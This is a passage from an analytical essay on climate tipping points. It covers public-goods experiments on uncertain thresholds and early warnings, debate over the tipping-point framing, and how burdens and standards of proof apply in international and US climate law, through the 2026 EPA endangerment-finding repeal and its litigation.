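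However, players without a threshold also had no €15 loss to fear, so the larger stakes alone might explain why players with a threshold gave more. A version in which the €15 loss shrank gradually with each chip contributed would show whether the threshold itself makes players give more.

The dividing line of 15.8 chips also depends on the stakes that Barrett and Dannenberg chose. If crossing the threshold had cost each player €95 instead of €15, their formula would predict cooperation even with a range from 100 to 200. The experiments support the claim that a wide enough range undermines cooperation, but they can't show how wide it would have to be for the climate, because nobody knows the loss from crossing a climate threshold or the cost of avoiding it.

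### Warnings that arrive halfway

If a narrower range of possible thresholds helps people cooperate, early-warning signals might help countries cooperate as a threshold approaches. A real warning would come after years of uncertainty, when people had already settled into habits. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people at the University of Western Australia.

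They used Milinski's ten rounds and groups of six, and gave each player $40. Members of a group that missed the threshold lost 90% of their remaining money. In one version the threshold was $120. In the others, the players knew only that it was a random amount between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

| Information about the threshold | Average paid per group | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
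|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

Only the narrower warning clearly raised contributions in the second half. It also seemed to raise the chance of success from 42% to 61%, but with ten groups in each version, a difference that large could easily be luck.

Groups given the wider warning were no safer, even though they paid slightly more. A group that pays $101 has a 42% chance of success if the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, but only about a 24% chance if it lies between $84 and $156, because the warning rules out the low thresholds that the group might have met by luck. Better information can therefore show people that they are less safe than they thought, and they would have to pay more to be as safe as they had assumed.

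Even with the narrower warning, only two groups in ten raised the $132 that would have made them completely safe. That was $22 each, just $2 more than an equal share of the midpoint.

The groups with an unknown threshold did better here than in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, where almost none had any chance of reaching it. The players could watch each other for ten rounds and respond, as governments can. The range of possible thresholds also started at $0, so every dollar contributed reduced the risk, whereas in the chip game the first 100 chips did not reduce it at all.

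Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that uncertainty may have to shrink to somewhere between 30% and 10% of the threshold before people act together. The two experiments don't fit one figure neatly. In one, a range of $108 to $132, which is 10% either side of the midpoint, raised contributions. In the other, every group failed with a range of 135 to 165 chips, also 10% either side, and some groups succeeded with a range of 145 to 155, only about 3% either side.

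In their next experiment, *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell added the possibility that the threshold is closer than people thought. They recruited 750 people online and put them in groups of five, with 25 groups in each version of the experiment. Each player had 40 tokens. Some groups played the first half believing that the threshold lay between 50 and 150 tokens, and were then warned that it lay between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155.

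Contributions rose sharply after both warnings, and all 25 groups that received the more precise one paid at least 100 tokens, the original midpoint. But only nine of them reached 150, the new midpoint, as did only seven of the groups with the less precise warning. Seven of the 25 groups that knew from the start that the threshold was between 100 and 200 also reached 150. The increase after the warnings did not make up for the slow start. A group that had paid 60 tokens by the halfway point needed 90 more to reach 150, and the rules allowed it to pay at most 100.

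Knowing the threshold also helped less when groups had to contribute a larger share of their tokens. Every group succeeded when it knew that the threshold was 100 tokens, half of what its members had. When the known threshold was 150, or three-quarters, only 16 of 25 groups succeeded. A known threshold makes cooperation stable, but players must still be willing to contribute enough.

Even the less precise of these warnings would be hard to provide for the climate. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* that the usual statistical signals can have explanations other than an approaching tipping point.

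### What the public makes of tipping points

Players in the games never heard the words "tipping point", so the games do not show how people respond to the term. Kopp and colleagues describe two studies that address this question more directly, and note that such studies are scarce.

In 2022 F. J. Formanski and colleagues randomly assigned members of the public to read that climate change proceeds linearly, to read about tipping points, or to read nothing about the climate. The linear and tipping-point groups did not differ significantly in how effective they thought action could be, or in how controllable they thought climate change and its catastrophic effects were.

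Rob Bellamy's 2023 survey of the British public found that fewer people knew about tipping points than about climate change in general. Respondents were also more doubtful that society could respond effectively to tipping points.

Bellamy's result compares beliefs about tipping events and gradual warming, so it does not establish that talk of tipping points discourages people. Tipping events may really be harder to deal with, and people's greater doubt about dealing with them may be accurate. Formanski's experiment is better evidence about the effect of a message because participants were randomly assigned what to read. It does not support the idea that reading about tipping points either inspires confidence in action or destroys it. An effect too small for the experiment to detect might still matter across a whole population, and neither study followed people long enough to see what they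 did.

Government negotiators are not much clearer about the idea. Kopp and colleagues report that, in interviews and a survey, many participants in the 2017 climate talks confused tipping points with the temperature limits governments had agreed on. If so, some negotiators may already have been treating the threshold as known, at 1.5 or 2 °C. In the games, a known threshold helps only if it is the real one.

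### Urgency without action

Kopp and colleagues argue that the tipping-point framing conveys urgency without giving people much basis for action. They accept that fear attracts attention and online engagement but, drawing on psychology and political science, doubt that this attention leads to policy.

People tend to act in advance against threats that seem fairly certain and close in time and place, but tipping points are uncertain, global and diffuse. In democracies, policy often changes after an event makes a crisis obvious, if people have already worked out a remedy. A flood or heatwave can make a crisis obvious, but a tipping event may be impossible to recognise while it is happening. Kopp told Grist, an environmental news site, that nobody will ever announce that "today is the day the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing".

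They also propose a test of whether the idea is useful to governments, which is to name something a government would do if, and only if, it knew that a tipping point was about to be crossed. For most tipping elements, they find only faster emissions cuts, which are worthwhile anyway, and emergency measures such as reflecting sunlight. Rapid ice loss is an exception, because planners in some places already allow for it in coastal defences. But these planners do so by preparing for a large rise in sea level, which doesn't require the concept of a tipping point.

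They want scientists to drop the framing and instead describe each danger by its own features, such as whether it is abrupt or irreversible, and to say plainly when its likelihood is unknown. They argue that scientists can't identify a temperature that separates today's already dangerous climate from a catastrophic one, so every fraction of a degree matters and passing any particular figure is no reason to give up.

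Much of this argument applies general findings to a case that few people have studied. Kopp and colleagues acknowledge this and describe several of their claims as hypotheses to test, including the claim that talk of tipping points encourages fear and doomism, the belief that it is too late to act. Formanski's results don't support that hypothesis, but they don't refute it. The ozone hole was remote and invisible, yet it helped to persuade governments. But it had already happened when scientists reported it, so it may have persuaded them in the way Kopp and colleagues think a flood does.

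The message that "every fraction of a degree matters" fits a threshold that could be anywhere in a range, so that any further warming adds some risk. It may well be more accurate than "we are near a tipping point", but it doesn't give any country a reason to pay for a benefit that mostly goes to others, so countries can still gain by free riding. In the experiments, groups with no threshold, for whom every chip contributed brought the same small benefit, gave the least.

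Lenton, whose papers established the vocabulary of tipping elements, told Grist by email that the critique misrepresented his and his colleagues' efforts to clarify what they meant. He said that tipping points are real and well established in both climate and social systems, and that readers might wrongly conclude that they don't exist. He added that, in his experience, the framing can help people understand.

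The first part of this reply is a fair warning to readers, but Kopp and colleagues do not deny that ice sheets or the AMOC could reorganise. They object to grouping such different changes under one label and to implying that each has a single threshold. Lenton drew on personal experience to judge whether the label helps, while his critics relied mostly on inference from other subjects. The definition that scientists proposed in Paris might settle part of the disagreement over meaning, but it wouldn't establish how the term affects an audience.

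### From student groups to governments

In most versions of the games, groups were randomly assigned their thresholds, and little else differed between them. The games are therefore good evidence that uncertainty about a threshold can by itself cause cooperation to fail, but weaker evidence that this uncertainty is what holds back governments.

Barrett and Dannenberg thought their results matched the climate negotiations, in which countries had agreed on a goal, pledged less than it required and seemed likely to deliver even less. They do match, but countries would behave the same way without any influence from the threshold if warming did only gradual harm, which also creates a prisoners' dilemma, or if voters disliked high fuel prices.

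The players also differ from governments in ways that could push the result in either direction. They were equals who spent small sums of their own and faced the loss at the end of the session, whereas governments spend other people's money, differ greatly in wealth and emissions, and would leave most of the loss to their successors. But governments can also negotiate for decades, punish each other and sign treaties. Hurlstone and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether a 100-token range corresponds to the uncertainty countries face, or whether the share of their money players had to give resembles the cost of meeting the Paris limits.

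Inequality alone need not prevent cooperation. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and others with a known threshold, in which three players in each group of six started out poorer than the rest. Groups succeeded much more often when players could announce pledges, because the rich could signal that they would make up for what the poor could not pay. In another game with a known threshold, by Milinski and colleagues, groups succeeded modestly more often when they had to reach an intermediate target by the halfway point. These results give some support to pledges and interim targets, though players with an unknown threshold broke most of their pledges.

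The games leave out the question that most divides the two sides over climate tipping points, which is whether a threshold exists at all. Every player knew that there was one, and usually knew that each value in a stated range was equally likely. In the climate dispute, a government that doesn't want to pay can question whether there is a threshold. Hurlstone and colleagues report that uncertainty also harms cooperation when players don't know the probabilities, which is closer to the real case. But no version included a player who rejected the threshold for lack of evidence, so the games can't show how much that objection weakens cooperation.

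The experiments suggest that governments may fail to act even if they all accept the threshold argument. A single decision-maker weighing an uncertain threshold against the cost of avoiding it may find large cuts worthwhile. But ten players with the same information, each hoping the others would pay, gave far less than was best for the group. A country's inaction is therefore poor evidence that its government doubts the science.

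Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that treaties have to punish countries that don't cooperate, because an uncertain threshold doesn't deter them. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so each country had a reason to join as long as the others did. MARPOL, a treaty on pollution from ships, required tankers to meet technical standards that became more worthwhile for each country as more countries adopted them. Barrett and Dannenberg accept that climate change is a harder problem than ozone or oil spills. But governments choose when a trade restriction takes effect, so it can deter a country even if nobody ever finds out where the threshold is.

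## Who must prove what in climate law

Scientists can leave a question open, but a judge has to rule for one side even when the evidence is incomplete. Lawyers have therefore worked out detailed rules for who must prove a danger, what they must prove, and how strong the proof must be. International bodies and the United States have set very different rules for the climate.

### The burden and the standard

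The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence falls short, and the standard of proof determines how much evidence is enough. In the Trail Smelter case, for example, a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide into Washington State, where it damaged crops and trees. The United States complained, so it had the burden of proof. In 1941 an international tribunal held that no state may let fumes from its territory injure another country if the case is serious and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (United Nations, 2025) quotes this ruling when it sets out states' duty to prevent pollution.

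"Clear and convincing" is a higher standard than the one in most civil cases, where a claim only has to be more likely true than not. Courts don't attach an exact figure to "clear and convincing", but suppose it means a 75% probability, and a farmer's crop died downwind of the smelter. The table shows who would win under each combination of burden and standard.

| Chance that the fumes killed the crop | US must prove it, over 50% | US must prove it, 75% | Canada must disprove it, over 50% | Canada must disprove it, 75% |
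|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Canada | Canada | Canada | US |
| 60% | US | Canada | US | US |
| 80% | US | US | US | US |

Under the lower standard of proof, the burden matters only if the evidence is exactly balanced. Under the higher standard, it decides every case in which the disputed claim has a 25% to 75% chance of being true, because neither side can prove its point.

Likewise, if a nearby tipping threshold has a probability of 0.30 and the standard of proof is 75%, a scientist who has to prove that the threshold is near will fail, and so will an emitter who has to prove that it isn't. Critics who demand clear proof of a nearby threshold therefore need to justify both where they place the burden and the standard they set.

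The law can also change what people have to prove. Someone who cannot prove that a threshold is near may easily prove a serious risk that it is. Much of environmental law requires proof of risk.

### What the treaties require

Governments agreed on the best-known legal version of the precautionary principle at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, when a danger could do serious or irreversible damage, governments "shall" not use the absence of "full scientific certainty" as an excuse to put off cost-effective steps to protect the environment.

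The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which opened for signature at the same meeting, has a similar rule in Article 3.3. Under that article, governments "should take precautionary measures to anticipate, prevent or minimize the causes of climate change". The article repeats the rule about certainty, with "should" in place of "shall", and adds that climate policies should be cost-effective so as to bring "global benefits at the lowest possible cost".

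Under these rules, a minister may not justify delay on the grounds that, for example, climate models give different results for the AMOC. The minister may still argue that a measure costs too much for what it achieves, or that another would do the same job more cheaply. The rules don't require emitters to prove that their emissions are safe.

The rules also apply only once there is a threat, and neither text defines how much evidence is needed to establish one. A critic can accept both and still argue that nobody has shown a nearby threshold to be a threat. The word "full" weakens the rules further, because a government can ask for reasonable evidence without asking for full certainty.

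The reference to cost gives governments less room to avoid action than it seems to. A cost-effective measure is the cheapest way of reaching a given goal, so governments can use the test to choose between, say, wind farms and insulation. They can't use it to decide how much warming to allow, which is the main question for people who argue about an unknown threshold.

### The world court on uncertainty

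In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires states to do about greenhouse gases. The court issued its advisory opinion on 23 July 2025. The opinion is not binding, but governments and other courts take such opinions seriously.

The judges held that every state must use due diligence, meaning the care one can reasonably expect of it, to prevent significant harm to the climate. This duty becomes stricter as the harm becomes more probable or serious. A danger of unknown probability could therefore still require a good deal of care if the harm would be grave.

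The judges wrote that states should not "refrain from or delay taking actions of prevention" because the science is uncertain. They also adopted a test from a 2011 opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, under which a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". Caroline Foster, a legal scholar at the University of Auckland, reads the judges as saying unequivocally that the precautionary principle applies where the science is uncertain.

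"Plausible indications" is a low bar, but a claim does not meet it merely because nobody can rule it out. The claim that the AMOC could shut down would probably meet it, given the mechanism that could cause a shutdown and the models in which it does. The judges also expected states to look for the scientific information they need, so a rich country that has made no effort to find it cannot plead ignorance. A country without the resources to obtain or use the information may have an excuse.

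The judges don't mention tipping points in their account of climate science or their discussion of due diligence, even though they had met with climate scientists. According to Carbon Brief's *ICJ*, they spoke privately with the chair of the IPCC and eight others in November 2024. Their opinion relies mainly on IPCC reports, which the participating states agreed were the best available science. The judges found that accumulated emissions were already causing significant harm and noted that the risks grow with every increment of warming. This was enough to establish the duty without a threshold. The only "threshold" in the opinion's opening summary of its findings on the Paris Agreement is the 1.5 °C limit, a goal that governments chose.

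The opinion does shift the burden of proof in one situation. If a state is outside one of the climate treaties and doesn't cooperate with the treaty's members in an equivalent way, it has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies meet its general duties. This is relevant to the United States, which never joined the Kyoto Protocol and left the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

The judges were stricter about compensation. Some states wanted them to presume that a polluter's wrongful acts had caused the damage, but the judges refused. A state that claims compensation has to show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the wrongful act and its own loss, which may be hard when many countries contributed. The tribunal in the Trail case had made a similar distinction. It found no proven damage after 1937, but still ordered limits on the smelter's fumes to prevent future damage.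 People can reasonably require less evidence for preventing a harm than for making someone pay for it.

Germany's Constitutional Court considered tipping points in a March 2021 decision. It held that lawmakers must take account of sufficiently reliable indications that serious or irreversible damage is possible, even if the causes are uncertain. It also noted that limiting warming to 1.5 °C would make tipping less likely. But it found the science too uncertain to determine a particular temperature limit, and left that choice largely to the legislature. The judges struck down part of the climate law on other grounds, because it left too much of the emissions cuts until after 2030.

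### What "endanger" means in American law

American judges faced the problem of incomplete evidence in a 1970s case about lead in gasoline. Lead was plainly poisonous in large doses, but nobody knew how much of the lead in people's blood came from car exhaust. The Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The agency ordered refiners to use less lead, and the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, sued, arguing that the EPA needed proof of actual harm.

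In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) narrowly rejected that argument. The majority held that endangering people means threatening them with harm, whether or not the harm ever happens. A small risk of great harm can therefore endanger people as much as a large risk of minor harm. The judges also distinguished the roughly 95% certainty that scientists often require from the civil court standard of just over 50%. The agency could draw conclusions from suspected links and incomplete data, but not from hunches or wild guesses.

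The following year Congress wrote a similar idea into the law. The law, as quoted in the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), requires the EPA to set standards for new vehicles if their emissions contribute to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare".

The Supreme Court applied that wording to greenhouse gases in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The EPA had refused to regulate them, partly because the science was uncertain. By five votes to four, the justices held that some remaining uncertainty was not by itself a sufficient reason. The agency had to find that the gases endanger people, find that they don't, or explain why the uncertainty was too profound for a reasoned judgment. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought the EPA had already given such an explanation, and that nothing in the law required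 it to decide.

The majority's rule requires an agency to give reasons for saying "we don't know", whereas the razor lets a critic dismiss a claim without explaining why the evidence is too poor to judge. But the rule applies only to agencies that the law has told to decide, not to private sceptics.

In its December 2009 endangerment finding, the EPA concluded that six greenhouse gases in the atmosphere endanger public health and welfare and that vehicle emissions contribute to the danger. Industry groups and several states objected that the agency had never identified the concentration at which the gases become dangerous. The D.C. Circuit rejected this objection in 2012. Relying on *Ethyl*, it held that danger depends on both probability and severity, so the Clean Air Act doesn't require the EPA to identify a precise threshold before regulating.

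But the EPA based its finding mainly on effects such as heat, floods and worse air, not on the possibility that a tipping point is near. Nobody has shown that an American court would accept a finding based on tipping risk alone.

### Two reports on uncertainty

On 1 August 2025 the EPA proposed to withdraw its endangerment finding. Besides giving legal reasons, it argued that there was "insufficient reliable information" to conclude that vehicle emissions endanger people, according to *The Legal Case Against the EPA’s Rescission of the Endangerment Finding*. This was the third answer under *Massachusetts v. EPA*, that the science was too uncertain to judge.

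The evidence for this claim came from an Energy Department report, published in July and written by five scientists whom the department had recruited to criticise the usual account of climate change. They stressed that climate models disagree and that the climate varies naturally. They argued that warming would probably do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and that American emissions cuts would have too small an effect to detect.

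In September the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published their own review. It concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate, that later research had resolved much of what was uncertain at the time, and that the evidence of present and future harm was beyond scientific dispute.

Neither report's main conclusions depended on a tipping point. The Academies expected climate change to become more severe with every ton of greenhouse gas, which holds with or without a tipping point. A tipping point would do more to weaken the Energy Department's case, because a low estimate of the damage from gradual warming doesn't limit the damage from the collapse of an ice sheet or the AMOC.

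A federal judge then declared on 30 January 2026 that the Energy Department's group had broken a law requiring open meetings, public records and balanced membership, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. The ruling concerned procedure and did not decide whether the scientists were right.

### Repeal without a new finding

The EPA completed the repeal on 12 February 2026, published it on 18 February, and put it into effect on 20 April. It also abolished all greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles. In EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the agency gave three main reasons:

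- **The meaning of the law.** "Air pollution" in the Clean Air Act means pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, so it doesn't cover global warming.
- **Major questions.** Under a doctrine of the Supreme Court, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance, and Congress never gave it here.
- **Futility.** Ending all greenhouse-gas emissions from American vehicles would lower the global temperature in 2100 by only about 0.037 °C.

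The EPA dropped the argument that the science was too uncertain. It said it was making no new finding about the climate and was not relying on the Energy Department's report, though it remarked that rising emissions had done less harm than it expected in 2009. The Salata Institute's *The Legal Reasoning Behind the Endangerment Rescission* suggests that the agency probably thought its scientific claims would be vulnerable in court.

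The first two reasons are about who may decide, and they would apply even if scientists knew exactly where every threshold lay. The third is about risk, so it matters that the thresholds are unknown. Warming too small to measure can still be important. The EPA pointed out that 0.037 °C is much less than the recent variability in measured global temperature, which was 0.14 °C between 2016 and 2025. But suppose again that a threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 1.5 to 4.0 °C, and that the planet is at 1.5 °C. An extra 0.037 °C then has about a 1.5% chance of crossing it. If crossing would cost $50 trillion, the same invented figure as before, avoiding that warming is worth about $740 billion. If the range extends to 9.0 °C, it is worth about $250 billion.

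These calculations show that the comparison with measured variability is the wrong test. Regulators should instead compare the harm avoided, including the harm from a possible tipping event, with the cost. The calculations don't show that the vehicle standards were worthwhile. The EPA put the standards' cost in the trillions of dollars and estimated that the most recent ones would prevent only about half of the 0.037 °C.

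The futility argument also depends on looking at one source at a time. In 2009 the EPA estimated that vehicles in the United States produced 4.3% of the world's greenhouse-gas emissions. About 23 sources of that size would account for all of them, and cuts at each could be called futile. The agency argued then that every contributor must do its part, but it now holds that the law doesn't let it count foreign emissions in that way. The International Court of Justice, by contrast, held that under international law, conduct that is insignificant in isolation can still breach a state's duty if it adds to a serious combined harm.

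### The case in the courts

Opponents sued as soon as the EPA published the repeal. The Harvard programme lists challenges from public health and environmental groups, eighteen young people, an association of electric-vehicle businesses, and 24 states joined by a dozen counties and cities. The states' case is called *Massachusetts v. EPA*, like the 2007 case.

The D.C. Circuit has moved slowly. In April it set deadlines for preliminary motions but none for the main arguments, according to *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026), a post by a blogger who supports the repeal. On 29 July most of the challengers asked the judges to pause the case for 30 days, so that the EPA would have to redo its futility analysis. Menton quotes their complaint that the agency had replaced the analysis in its proposal with a new one, using methods and data it had not disclosed before. He thinks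 their real aim is to delay a ruling until a new president takes office.

According to Johansson's *GHG Standards Repeal* (2026), the court had not made a final decision as of 8 December 2026. A separate challenge to the September repeal of most carbon limits for power plants is also pending.

The courts may rule without resolving the scientific dispute. The EPA presented each of its reasons as sufficient by itself, so the repeal could survive even if judges rejected the futility argument. If they accept that the Clean Air Act doesn't cover global warming, later administrations could not use it to regulate greenhouse gases, however strong the evidence became, unless Congress changed the law.

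### Why a legal rule is not an argument

The law does not always place the burden of proof on whoever warns of a danger. In the United States, for example, a company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Legislators chose this rule because they feared harmful drugs more than delays to useful ones, and because the company is best placed to run the trials.

A workable rule can still be a bad one. Patients may die while a useful drug awaits approval, and a different legislature might give them more weight. Precautionary rules also have a mixed record. Restricting lead in gasoline proved right, as Americans' blood lead fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, when they used less leaded fuel. The warning labels on saccharin proved to be a false alarm. Neither case settles who should bear the burden of proof for ocean currents.

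Laws also reflect who holds power. The EPA reversed a rule that had stood for sixteen years while saying it had made no new finding about the climate. The world court's approach requires a government to take plausible signs of an AMOC collapse into account, whereas the repeal bars the EPA from regulating vehicles because of those signs, even if it finds them convincing.
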